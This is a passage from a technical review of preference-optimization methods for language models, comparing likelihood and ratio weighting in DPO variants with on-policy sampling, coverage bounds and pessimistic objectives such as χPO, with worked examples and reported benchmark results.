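OCRM also changes the KL penalty, which makes it harder to tell how much the weights help. After each refit, it measures the penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT policy, on the grounds that the reward model is now accurate there. Ackermann and colleagues tested the two changes separately in single-seed summarization runs with Pythia-1B. Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6% against the reference summaries. Moving the KL reference without reweighting the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one weighted refit and 71.7% with two, so about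 two-thirds of the total gain appeared without any ratio weights.

### Ratio weights in the DPO loss

IS-DPO, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, puts the ratio directly into the DPO loss:

L_IS-DPO = −E[w(x, y_w, y_l) · log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))],

w(x, y_w, y_l) = [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

with a cap on w to limit variance. If π_ref wrote the pairs and can write everything that π_θ can, the uncapped loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss of online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of such ratios from molecular simulation to climate science, describe poor overlap between the two distributions as the normal case for sequence data.

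Each of the two factors in the weight w equals exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is a response's implicit reward. The weight therefore depends on the sum of the two implicit rewards, while the unweighted DPO loss depends on their difference. For example, a pair with implicit rewards of 0.1 for the chosen response and −0.1 for the rejected one has the same margin, 0.2, as a pair with rewards of −0.1 and −0.3. DPO gives both pairs the same loss. With β = 0.1, IS-DPO gives the first pair a weight of 1 and the second a weight of e^(−4), or about 0.02, because both responses in the second pair have become less likely.

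At the first training step π_θ equals π_ref, so every ratio is 1 and IS-DPO is identical to plain DPO. WPO already weights pairs unequally at that step, giving less weight to responses that are unlikely under π_ref. The two weightings are easiest to compare using raw sequence probabilities, before WPO normalizes for length. Because π_ref is frozen, a pair's denominator in IS-DPO never changes, so its uncapped ratio weight is its raw likelihood weight divided by that weight's initial value. If each response in a pair becomes half as likely, the pair loses three-quarters of its weight with either weighting. The difference is in the pairs' relative weights at the start. If one pair's raw likelihood weight is initially 1,000 times smaller than another's, it stays that much smaller until training changes the probabilities, whereas in IS-DPO the two pairs start with equal weights.

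### Why on-policy pairs would restore the KL penalty

Nguyen and colleagues justify the ratio with an argument about regularization. RLHF has an explicit KL penalty, but DPO must keep the policy near its reference through the shape of its loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, analysed how a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO does this. Let ρ be the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that DPO's margin is βρ. Training starts at ρ = 0, and a second-order Taylor expansion around that point gives

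L_DPO ≈ log 2 − (β/2) · E[ρ] + (β²/8) · E[ρ²].

Minimizing the linear term raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The squared term regularizes by pulling ρ back towards zero.

Whether this regularizer behaves like a KL penalty depends on who wrote the pairs. Write a(y) for the log-ratio of a response. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes only the sign of ρ, so the labels have no effect on ρ². If the two responses are independent draws from the same policy, the average gradient of ρ²/2 is

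E[∇(ρ²/2)] = 2 E[a(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] − 2 E[a(y)] · E[∇log π_θ(y)].

The average of ∇log π_θ over draws from the current policy is zero, because the probabilities sum to one for any parameter values, so the second part vanishes. The remaining average, E[a(y) ∇log π_θ(y)], is the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), so the squared term pushes the policy in the same direction as the KL penalty would.

For draws from π_ref, the second part does not vanish. The average of a(y) is now −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which turns the second part into

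2 KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) · E[∇log π_θ(y)].

A training step moves against the gradient, so this part lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy typically generates, both chosen and rejected. The effect grows as the policies diverge. The first part of the gradient still moves log-ratios back towards zero, but only for responses that the reference policy generates.

The squared term can be zero even when the policy has moved away from the reference. Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the stored data contains only A and B. Training then moves the policy to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The log-ratios of A and B have fallen by the same amount, so ρ and the squared term are both zero for the stored pair, although the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.83. On-policy sampling would reveal the shift immediately, because the policy now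 generates C most of the time.

Multiplying by the ratio weight turns averages over π_ref into averages over π_θ, which restores the match with the KL gradient. This is the main theoretical result for IS-DPO, and it concerns averages over all the responses that π_ref can generate. In the example, no weight restores the penalty for C, because C never appears in the data.

To illustrate the result, Nguyen and colleagues compared gradients in a toy problem with four responses, which have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy stays fairly close to the reference. With β = 0.05, it puts more than 99.9% of its probability on the second response, which the reference generates only 10% of the time. With strong regularization, the gradient of the unweighted squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient.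 With weak regularization, it diverged from the KL gradient and could point the opposite way. The gradient of the weighted term stayed closely aligned with the KL gradient throughout.

Tang and colleagues had found a similar pattern without using weights. They measured the KL divergence and the squared term while training language models on summarization data. The two moved together when β was large, but less closely when β was small and the policy moved far from its reference. In another example, they shifted a mixture of three Gaussians away from its starting point. The squared term had local minima where gradient descent could settle while the KL divergence was still large.

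This argument holds only where the Taylor expansion is accurate. At a margin of 1, the true DPO loss is 0.313 and the approximation gives 0.318. At a margin of 4, the true loss is 0.018 and the approximation gives 0.69, so the squared term no longer describes what DPO does. However, accuracy depends on βρ, not on ρ alone. With β = 0.01, ρ can reach 100 before the margin reaches 1, so the policy can move a long way while the expansion still holds. The argument is therefore most useful when β is small, which is also when over-optimization is most severe. For IPO, the expansion is exact because the loss is quadratic.

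### Results on Llama-3.2-3B

Nguyen and colleagues tested IS-DPO on Llama-3.2-3B after supervised fine-tuning. Their first task was summarizing Reddit posts. A gold reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B labelled the training pairs and later scored the trained models' summaries against the chosen ones. They trained for two epochs with β set to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, using three random seeds.

The comparison included three modified forms of DPO. RPO adds a supervised loss on the chosen responses, χPO adds a χ² divergence penalty, and the third method penalizes length. The χ² penalty punishes large probability ratios more severely than KL does. At β = 0.01, DPO, RPO and the length-penalized version peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then declined as their KL divergence grew. IS-DPO improved or held steady into the second epoch and stopped moving away from the reference policy when the square root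 of its KL divergence was about 5.5. But at β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and reached a higher win rate. IS-DPO had the highest average win rate at every β.

These results show that the ratio does more than slow training, since slower training alone would not have moved IS-DPO further from the reference at β = 0.1. But they do not establish that the ratio works by reproducing the KL penalty. The weights also shrink as the policy moves away from the data, which makes the updates smaller, and this alone could prevent the decline at low β.

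The dialogue experiments trained for one epoch with β = 0.05. The models in the first two rows were trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (Anthropic-HH), and those in the last two on UltraFeedback. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores the models' answers out of 10.

| | DPO | χPO | IS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 win rate | 71.1% | 67.2% | 74.0% |
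| Anthropic-HH, reward-model win rate | 81.8% | 81.3% | 84.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 5.81% | 6.85% | 6.33% |
| MT-Bench score | 5.39 | 5.09 | 5.44 |

On Anthropic-HH, IS-DPO gained about three points over DPO with both judges, and the results varied by less than a point between seeds. But the GPT-4 comparison used only 256 prompts, so a 74% win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points before accounting for the shared prompts. The evidence from UltraFeedback is weaker. IS-DPO leads DPO by 0.52 points on AlpacaEval 2, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, calculated the same way. χPO's lead over IS-DPO is equally uncertain.

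Nguyen and colleagues did not include WPO in their comparison. Ackermann and colleagues compared WPO with a method that uses a separate reward model and draws fresh samples during policy training. Neither set of experiments therefore isolates the effect of the denominator. Isolating it would require two runs with the same DPO loss and the same pairs, one with likelihood weights and the other with ratio weights.

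### When the denominator is unknown

The best defence of likelihood weights is that a ratio weight needs the probability of every stored response under the policy that wrote it, which public preference datasets rarely record. Someone could recompute the probabilities for the open models behind UltraFeedback by running each model on its own old responses with the original prompt format and sampling settings, but not for GPT-4 and Bard, which outsiders cannot run. Ackermann and colleagues reply that developers usually have access to the policy that collected the data. That was true in their experiments, where their own SFT models generated about 278,000 pairs. But they acknowledge that needing these probabilities is a limitation of OCRM, and they leave preference data from other policies to future work.

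Even complete records might not be enough, because the ratio formula assumes that the dataset is a plain sample of μ's outputs. If developers select pairs by score, as Zhou and colleagues did for their hybrid data, whether a response enters the dataset depends on the other responses to the same prompt as well as on its own probability, and dividing by μ(y|x) does not correct for that.

A developer can instead estimate the missing probabilities. When the original policy is unknown, Xu, Ye and colleagues (*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, 2025) fine-tune a model on the stored responses and use its probabilities as the denominator. Small errors in such an estimate compound across tokens. If the fitted model's probability is 1% too low for every token, the ratio for a 200-token response is about seven times too high, and the weight for a pair of such responses is more than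 50 times too high.

To reduce the damage from a wrong denominator, Xu and colleagues combine the ratio with a preference model, which predicts which response an annotator would choose. They first use this model to estimate how often new responses from the current policy would beat the stored ones. They then correct the estimate using the stored pairs. For each pair, they take the difference between the annotator's choice and the model's prediction, and weight it by the ratios of the two responses. If the preference model is accurate, these differences average zero, so errors in the denominator don't bias the estimate. If the denominator is accurate, the weighted differences cancel the preference model's errors. The estimate is therefore consistent when either component is correct, a property known as double robustness. But the method requires a preference model and new samples from the policy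 during training, and avoiding both was much of the reason for using DPO.

IS-DPO avoids the estimation problem by always dividing by π_ref, which adds little computation because the DPO loss already uses this probability. But on UltraFeedback, π_ref is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B that generated none of the responses. The same is true for Anthropic-HH, although there the SFT data included the chosen responses, which should have brought π_ref somewhat closer to μ. In both cases, the ratio measures how much the policy has changed since training began and doesn't correct the original gap between the model and the data.

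Dividing by the wrong policy can widen that gap. In the earlier three-response example, μ writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the current policy writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the reference probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, dividing the current policy's probabilities by them gives ratios of 2, 0.8 and 0.6. Weighting by these ratios raises A's share of the data from 70% to 86%, although the current policy writes A only 50% of the time.

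The guarantee that IS-DPO estimates the online loss therefore doesn't cover the experiments on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. The three-point gain on Anthropic-HH may be real, but an exact correction for off-policy data can't explain it. A more likely explanation is that IS-DPO, like WPO, gives a pair less weight as the policy becomes less likely to generate the pair's responses.

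## The view that only new samples can close the gap

Likelihood weights and ratio weights change how much each stored pair counts, but neither adds new pairs. According to a third view, the main problem with old preference data is what it leaves out, and the only remedy is to sample new responses from the current policy and compare them. The theory behind this view depends on *coverage*, which is how well the data-collecting policy μ represents the responses a target policy would give.

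### What the data leaves out

One measure of coverage is the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where π is the target policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest value of this ratio over all prompts and responses. Data has *global coverage* if a single constant C bounds the ratio for every possible policy. Because this includes policies that always give the same response, μ must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a less strict measure, the average of the ratio over responses from π.

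In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the current policy writes C 30% of the time and μ only 10%, so the largest ratio is 3 and the average is about 1.5. If a policy always gives a response that μ writes once in 10,000 tries, both equal 10,000.

Weighting cannot give influence to a response that appears in no stored pair. The dataset, the weights and the trained policy would be the same whether that response had the highest true reward or the lowest.

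An example from Huang and colleagues shows how this affects the reward that DPO learns. One prompt has four possible responses, and the dataset has 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy. That policy generates A half the time, B and C with a probability of 0.0005 each, and D otherwise. A has a reward of 0.5 and D a reward of 0. Either B or C has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which. About 13% of such datasets contain neither B nor C. In those datasets, "B is best" and "C is best" give the same loss on every stored pair, so their total losses are equal under any weighting of the pairs.

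Since a softmax model gives every response some probability, ratio weights are unbiased in principle. But suppose the current policy writes a certain response 30% of the time and μ writes it once in a million tries. A dataset of 63,000 pairs contains 126,000 responses. Even if they all answered the same prompt, there would be an 88% chance that this response was missing and so contributed nothing. In the other 12% of datasets, it would usually appear once, with a ratio of 300,000. A single dataset would need many millions of responses per prompt for these two errors to balance out, and the reduced UltraFeedback has only two per prompt.

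A response missing from the preference data can still gain or lose probability, because the network uses the same parameters for all responses. This sometimes helps. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, the reward is a linear function of a response's features, and the features of response 2 lie halfway between those of responses 1 and 3. If annotators prefer response 2 to response 1, the model can learn that response 3 is better still, even if nobody has compared it with anything. Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, training on 10,000 pairs drawn from only 50 of the responses. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. When they removed the shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, regardless of their quality.

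The data therefore doesn't have to contain every good response. It has to contain comparisons that reveal how each relevant feature affects the reward.

### A limit on every offline method

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define coverage in terms of features and derive a limit from it. Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each policy in the class has the form

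π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)),

where π_0 is the base policy, φ(x, y) is a fixed list of features, and θ contains one adjustable number per feature. The target is the optimal policy of the KL-regularized objective, which they assume belongs to this class. Error is the distance between the learned θ and the target's θ.

Coverage is the smallest C for which the features of responses to the same prompt have at most C times as much variance under the target policy as under the sampling policy, in every direction of feature space. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer cites a source, and the sampling policy cites one 1% of the time and the target policy 50% of the time. The variances are 0.0099 and 0.25, so C is about 25. A comparison between two answers that both cite a source, or that both don't, gives no information about the value of citing. C is therefore also the ratio of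 informative pairs under the two policies, since 50% of pairs from the target policy contain one answer of each kind, against only 2% from the sampling policy.

Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from labelled pairs drawn from the base policy needs on the order of C/ε² pairs to reduce the error to ε. In their hard case, the base policy produces one response almost all the time, while the target policy spreads its probability nearly evenly over many.

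The bound applies to every procedure that turns those pairs into a policy, including weighted DPO. WPO and IS-DPO compute their weights from the reference policy, which is known in advance, and the current policy, which is trained on the pairs, so the weights add no information about what annotators prefer. If another model wrote the pairs, that model's coverage replaces C and the same reasoning holds. Kim and colleagues also note that an existing method, essentially offline DPO without the reference term, matches one form of the bound when the target is nearly uniform. On such problems, no weighting could reduce the required number of pairs by more than a constant factor.

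Weighting may still be useful, because a constant factor can matter in practice and the theorem concerns the worst case in an idealized model. But the theorem rules out the strongest claim for weighting, that the right weights make old pairs as informative as new ones.

### How new rounds improve coverage

In each round of on-policy DPO, as Kim and colleagues analyse it, the current policy generates a batch of n pairs, annotators label them, and the learner fits the DPO loss to that batch, always with π_0 as the reference. If the policy starts a round at distance r from the target, its squared distance afterwards is at most proportional to C(r)/n, where C(r) is the worst coverage of any policy within distance r. A policy closer to the target has better coverage, so its next batch is more informative and brings it closer still.

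The table illustrates this with a starting distance of 3. It uses C(r) = e^(2r), which is always an upper bound in this setting, and a batch size that makes the squared distance after each round equal to 0.002 · C(r).

| Round | Distance at start | C(r) | Distance at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 6.0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.2 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 1.1 | 0.047 |

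By the same formula, drawing all four batches from the base policy would leave a distance of 0.45. Reaching 0.047 from base-policy pairs alone would take about 365 batches.

To reach a target error of ε, on-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of C · log(R/ε) and R²/ε² pairs, where R bounds the size of θ. With C = 1,000 and R = 5, and ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 requires 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,900 on-policy. An error of 0.01 requires 10 million offline and 250,000 on-policy. Both methods need many pairs at high precision, but there only the offline count is multiplied by C.

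On-policy training still depends partly on C, because the first batch comes from the base policy and must contain on the order of C pairs for the process to start working. If the base policy almost never shows some useful behaviour, sampling from it won't reveal that behaviour either. Kim and colleagues therefore also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, computed before training, that varies the features as informatively as possible. This removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. A response can therefore be useful without coming from the current policy, provided it is chosen to make the comparison informative.

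The on-policy learner also has the advantage of receiving new labels in every round. The theorem compares two learners with different information, because only one of them can keep asking annotators questions.

The assumptions also don't closely match language-model training. A real network learns its features during training, so its loss has no single minimum that each round is sure to find. The labels must follow the true preferences exactly, or the policy will converge to whatever the labeller prefers. Each batch must be larger than C, but nobody knows C for an actual model, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with R.

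### The experiments of Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on two tasks. For summarization, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on-policy for five rounds. In each round, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled two new summaries per prompt. The offline model trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model had clearly higher win rates and reward scores, while the offline model levelled off early and then got worse. However, the on-policy model saw five times as many labelled pairs. A test that isolated the effect of coverage would give the offline model the same number of pairs, all from the base policy.

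For general chat, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with a reward model as the labeller. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 32.0% before this training. Preference distillation replaces each chosen-or-rejected label with the reward model's estimated probability of that choice.

| | Offline, 3 epochs | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
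|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% |

On-policy DPO scored 4.2 points higher than offline DPO, or 2.4 points higher without the length correction. With 805 instructions, a score near 45% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Offline DPO gained 9.3 points over the starting model, about two-thirds of on-policy DPO's gain.

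New samples didn't guarantee steady progress. REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in reward, peaked at 43.8% in its third on-policy round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues had predicted a decline because REBEL measures each update from the latest policy instead of the original one, so the push towards high-reward responses builds up with each round.

### New samples without new labels

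In standard RLHF, a reward model trained on the original comparisons scores the new responses, so no annotator sees them. RLHF in this form therefore also turns a fixed set of pairs into a policy, and the lower bound of Kim and colleagues applies to it as much as to DPO. If RLHF still does better than DPO, it must be for some reason other than avoiding this bound.

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the KL penalty. They prove that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data with global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while RLHF needs data that covers only the policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

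The argument against DPO uses an example with three responses, only two of which the reference policy ever generates. Suppose it generates each of those two half the time, both have a true reward of 0, and β is 0.1. A policy that gives each a probability of 0.452 has implicit rewards of −0.01, close to the true value. But the two probabilities add up to only 0.905, so the third response gets nearly 10%. Since the reference policy never generates that response, the KL divergence is infinite. The DPO loss is unaffected because the difference between the two implicit rewards is still exactly right.

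With a softmax reference, the KL divergence is finite. It is about 1 if the reference gives the third response a probability of one in a million. The theorem also shows only that such a policy can fit the data, not that training will find it.

RLHF measures the penalty on responses that the policy generates, so the penalty immediately reflects a shift towards the third response. The penalty also limits how far the policy can move, because the trained policy must do at least as well on the learned objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. If all learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, moving away from the reference can raise the reward by at most 2R′, so the KL divergence cannot exceed 2R′/β. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is 20. The data only has to cover policies within the limit, but these policies can still make some rare responses far more likely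 than the reference does.

Song and colleagues therefore propose HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization), which keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled responses. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons and had a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for the same model trained with DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 26.0% before training on UltraFeedback, 28.4% after training with DPO and 30.7% after training with HyPO.

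These gains required new samples but no new labels, so part of DPO's shortfall comes from weak regularization rather than missing preference information. IS-DPO tries to apply the same penalty through its weights, but only to responses in the data. HyPO still had lower win rates than PPO on summarization, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

### Evidence that coverage is not the whole explanation

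Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested the coverage explanation directly. They trained models with the same IPO loss on either a fixed dataset or new pairs from the current policy. A preference model fitted to the fixed dataset labelled the new pairs, so the online learner had no additional information from the gold model that stood in for human judgement. The online learner still reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy.

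They then saved every pair from the online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new model on them offline. This model saw the same responses and labels as the online model, but in a different order. If the online model had done better because it saw a wider range of responses, the new model should have matched it. But in most cases the new model did little better than ordinary offline training. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, but heavier shuffling reduced it considerably.

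Data quality didn't explain the gap either. The final online policy wrote much better responses than the starting model, but training the starting model offline on pairs of those responses improved it only slightly. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, as in the first stage of on-policy training.

The shuffled data nearly closed the gap, however, on a dataset of chatbot conversations, and also with a loss that only imitates the better response in each pair. On two of three tasks, the remaining gap shrank as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference for large models than for the small ones in the main experiments.

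The shuffling result shows that a contrastive loss can use data poorly even when the coverage is there. This is consistent with the lower bound, which states the minimum amount of data any method needs. The result is more hopeful for weighting than the theory is, because the shuffled dataset still contains the responses the model needs at each stage, mixed with responses from other stages. A weight based on the current policy's likelihood would favour the pairs that suit the current stage and might restore some of the lost order. Training WPO or IS-DPO on the shuffled data would test this. In practice, though, such a dataset exists only after someone has run online training.

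### Fading weights as early stopping

Nguyen and colleagues accept that ratio weights are biased when the policy generates responses that the reference policy cannot, but they regard the bias as useful. The weighted loss averages only over the part of the policy's output that the reference could also have generated. Training slows as the weights shrink, which they call an implicit form of early stopping. In their experiments, the average ratio fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs had much influence.

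In the earlier example where the data lacked response C, training lowered the probabilities of A and B from 0.4 to 0.1 each and raised C's to 0.8. At that point, the ratio weight for a pair of A and B is 0.25 · 0.25, or about 0.06, so updates are 16 times smaller than they would be without weights. The smaller updates make a further shift towards C less likely, but they don't reverse the earlier shift. The weights would shrink just as much if C were the best response, and stopping early would then be a mistake.

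Anyone who answers the coverage argument by pointing to early stopping accepts the argument's main point, because the weights keep the model from going far beyond what the data can support but don't extend that support.

### Competing only with policies the data covers

Other methods build this caution into the objective. In offline reinforcement learning, *pessimism* means assuming that responses about which the data reveals little may be bad. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose, because it lets a policy make a rare response vastly more likely at little cost. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward:

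β log(π_θ/π_ref) becomes β[π_θ/π_ref + log(π_θ/π_ref)].

When the trained policy makes a response 100 times more likely than the reference policy does, the term in brackets is 104.6, compared with 4.6 in DPO. The model can therefore represent a large reward without a large change in probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy can make a response up to about e^10 (22,000) times more likely, while χPO's limit is around 11 times, up to a constant factor.

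In the example with four responses, suppose B is the best, the data contains neither B nor C, and the learner wrongly concludes that C is best. With β = 0.05, DPO gives C a probability of 96%, and the average true reward falls from 0.25 under the reference policy to 0.02. With the same mistaken reward and β, χPO gives C only 0.5% and A, the safe choice, 99%, for an average true reward of about 0.50. Neither method finds B. Raising β to 0.15 helps DPO a good deal here, since it then gives A 94%, but Huang and colleagues prove that as the dataset grows, no choice of β lets DPO improve as fast as χPO.

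Their guarantee is that, for any comparison policy π, χPO's shortfall in reward is at most proportional to the square root of C_π/n, where C_π is the average ratio defined earlier and n is the number of pairs. In the example, C_π is 2 for the policy that always writes A and 2,000 for the policy that always writes B, so with 1,000 pairs χPO could plausibly match the first but not the second. Huang and colleagues describe this guarantee as essentially the best that a purely offline method can achieve. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even if the policy one wants to match is well covered.

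POWER, which Rashidinejad and Tian introduced in *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), offers a similar guarantee using a different method. It trains a policy to do well even under an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data, and adds a weighted entropy term. Its guarantee is also relative only to the best policy that the data covers.

χPO also avoided over-optimization in the summarization experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, but its guarantee, like that of IS-DPO, assumes that the reference policy wrote the pairs. On UltraFeedback, χPO penalizes distance from the starting model, which isn't the same as distance from the data. A response that is common in the dataset but rare under the starting model then incurs a heavy penalty, even though annotators have compared many like it.

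## Whether weighting corrects the implicit reward

In DPO, the implicit reward is computed from the policy's probabilities, so weighting the preference pairs can't change one without changing the other. Weighting can therefore be judged by whether it brings the learned reward closer to the true one, which is a narrower question than whether it raises win rates. The answer depends largely on whether the network can express the true reward.

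### How pair frequencies decide what DPO learns

Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection. The network can express only some implicit rewards, and with unlimited labels DPO picks the one that minimizes

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(p*(y, y′) ‖ p_r(y, y′)).

The sum runs over all compared pairs, and n is the number of times annotators compared each pair. The first response wins with probability p* under the true reward and p_r under the candidate reward r. If the network can express the true reward, every term can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine how DPO trades off errors across pairs. Weighting a pair's loss has the same effect as multiplying its count by that weight, as long as the weight doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose.

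Suppose the model must assign the same reward difference, θ, to two pairs whose true differences are +1 and −1. This could happen if annotators want detail for one kind of prompt and brevity for another, and the network treats the two kinds alike. Annotators choose the first response 73% of the time in the first pair and 27% in the second. The best fit makes σ(θ) equal to the weighted average of these rates. Equal weights give 50%, so θ = 0. Giving the first pair three times the weight of the second gives 61.6%, so θ is about 0.47. If both true differences were +1, both rates would be 73% and every weighting would give θ = 1.

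In the large-data limit, such weights change the learned reward only when the model can't fit all the preferences. Even then, they reduce the error on some pairs by increasing it on others. If the current policy produces the first pair three times as often as the second, the 3-to-1 weights lower the average loss on its pairs from 0.693 to 0.666. A model that could fit both pairs would reach 0.582, so the weights remove only about a quarter of the excess loss. The weighted model also ranks the second pair wrongly, whereas the unweighted model was undecided.

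### When the projection goes wrong

Gopalan and colleagues prove that this dependence on frequencies can make DPO harmful. In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the reference policy writes each a third of the time, and the policy has a single parameter:

π_θ(A), π_θ(B), π_θ(C) ∝ e^θ, e^(−θ), 1.

Raising the probability of A therefore always lowers the probability of B, the best response. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO learns that A is better than C and raises θ, which makes B less likely. The proof is for large β, but the table shows the same effect at β = 1. The last row gives the optimum of the KL-regularized objective under the true reward.

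| Comparisons that dominate the data | θ | Probability of B | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.0 | 9% | 0.85 |
| A and B | −0.5 | 51% | 1.20 |
| B and C | −2.0 | 87% | 1.75 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 66% | 1.42 |

The reference policy has an average reward of 1, so training makes the model worse in the first row. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't do this, because it can always keep the reference policy. In the third row, DPO earns more reward than RLHF but moves further from the reference than the KL penalty justifies.

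The reference policy generates every response often, and the proof assumes unlimited labels and an exact minimum, so poor coverage, too few labels and failed optimization can't explain the error. A suitable reweighting would correct the first row, but choosing it requires knowing which comparisons deserve more weight.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, makes the result depend less on frequencies. It adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, to absorb the part of the true reward that the network can't express. Without a constraint, δ could absorb the whole reward and the policy would learn nothing, so a penalty keeps the average of δ(y)∇log π_ref(y) near zero. To a first approximation, δ then doesn't affect which policy RLHF would choose. In the example, the penalty forces A and B to have the same δ. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5,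 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which δ absorbs. The resulting θ is −0.5/β whatever the frequencies, and this matches the RLHF solution when β is large.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam-style questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO is far too large to be sampling noise. It suggests that misspecification matters for real models, although the auxiliary variables might help for other reasons too. The comparison also included IPO and another variant of DPO, but no method that uses likelihood or ratio weights.

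### Preferences that need not follow Bradley-Terry

The projection result assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pan and colleagues drop this assumption and start from the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, π_w and π_l. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, and the policy can take any form, the DPO loss is lowest at

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

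The implicit reward is then log(π_w/π_l), plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 60% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, and another kind makes up the rest. The policy's odds of giving the first kind are then 3.5 times the reference's with β = 1, and 3.5^10, or about 276,000, times the reference's with β = 0.1.

The independence assumption makes the odds of choosing y over y′ equal to π_w(y)π_l(y′)/(π_w(y′)π_l(y)), which is a Bradley-Terry model with reward log(π_w/π_l). Cyclic preferences violate this assumption. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time, no reward fits all three pairs. With equal weights, DPO gives the three responses equal rewards, but extra weight on one pair gives that pair's winner a higher reward than its loser. The weights therefore change the solution for cyclic preferences, even if the network has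 unlimited capacity.

In this formula, multiplying the loss by w(y_w) · w(y_l) multiplies both π_w and π_l by w, up to constants, so their ratio and the learned reward stay the same. Weighting by only one of the two responses changes the reward. It becomes log(π_w/π_l) − log w with the rejected response alone and log(π_w/π_l) + log w with the chosen response alone. If two responses have length-normalized weights of 0.5 and 0.6, and β = 0.1, the log w term changes the odds between them by a factor of about 6.

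Weighting by the chosen response therefore adds a bonus for responses that are already likely under the policy, and the bonus grows as they become more likely. This could partly explain why Zhou and colleagues often got worse results from that variant than from plain DPO. The opposite bias, towards unlikely responses, doesn't seem to matter much, since weighting by the rejected response alone performed about as well as the full weight.

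### Why weights can matter early and fade later

These results describe the end of training with unlimited labels. A real dataset usually has one label per pair, and a large network may be able to fit them all. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights gradually lose their influence in that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions at first but had almost no effect after 1,000 epochs. Changing the weights altered individual predictions about as little as changing the random seed did.

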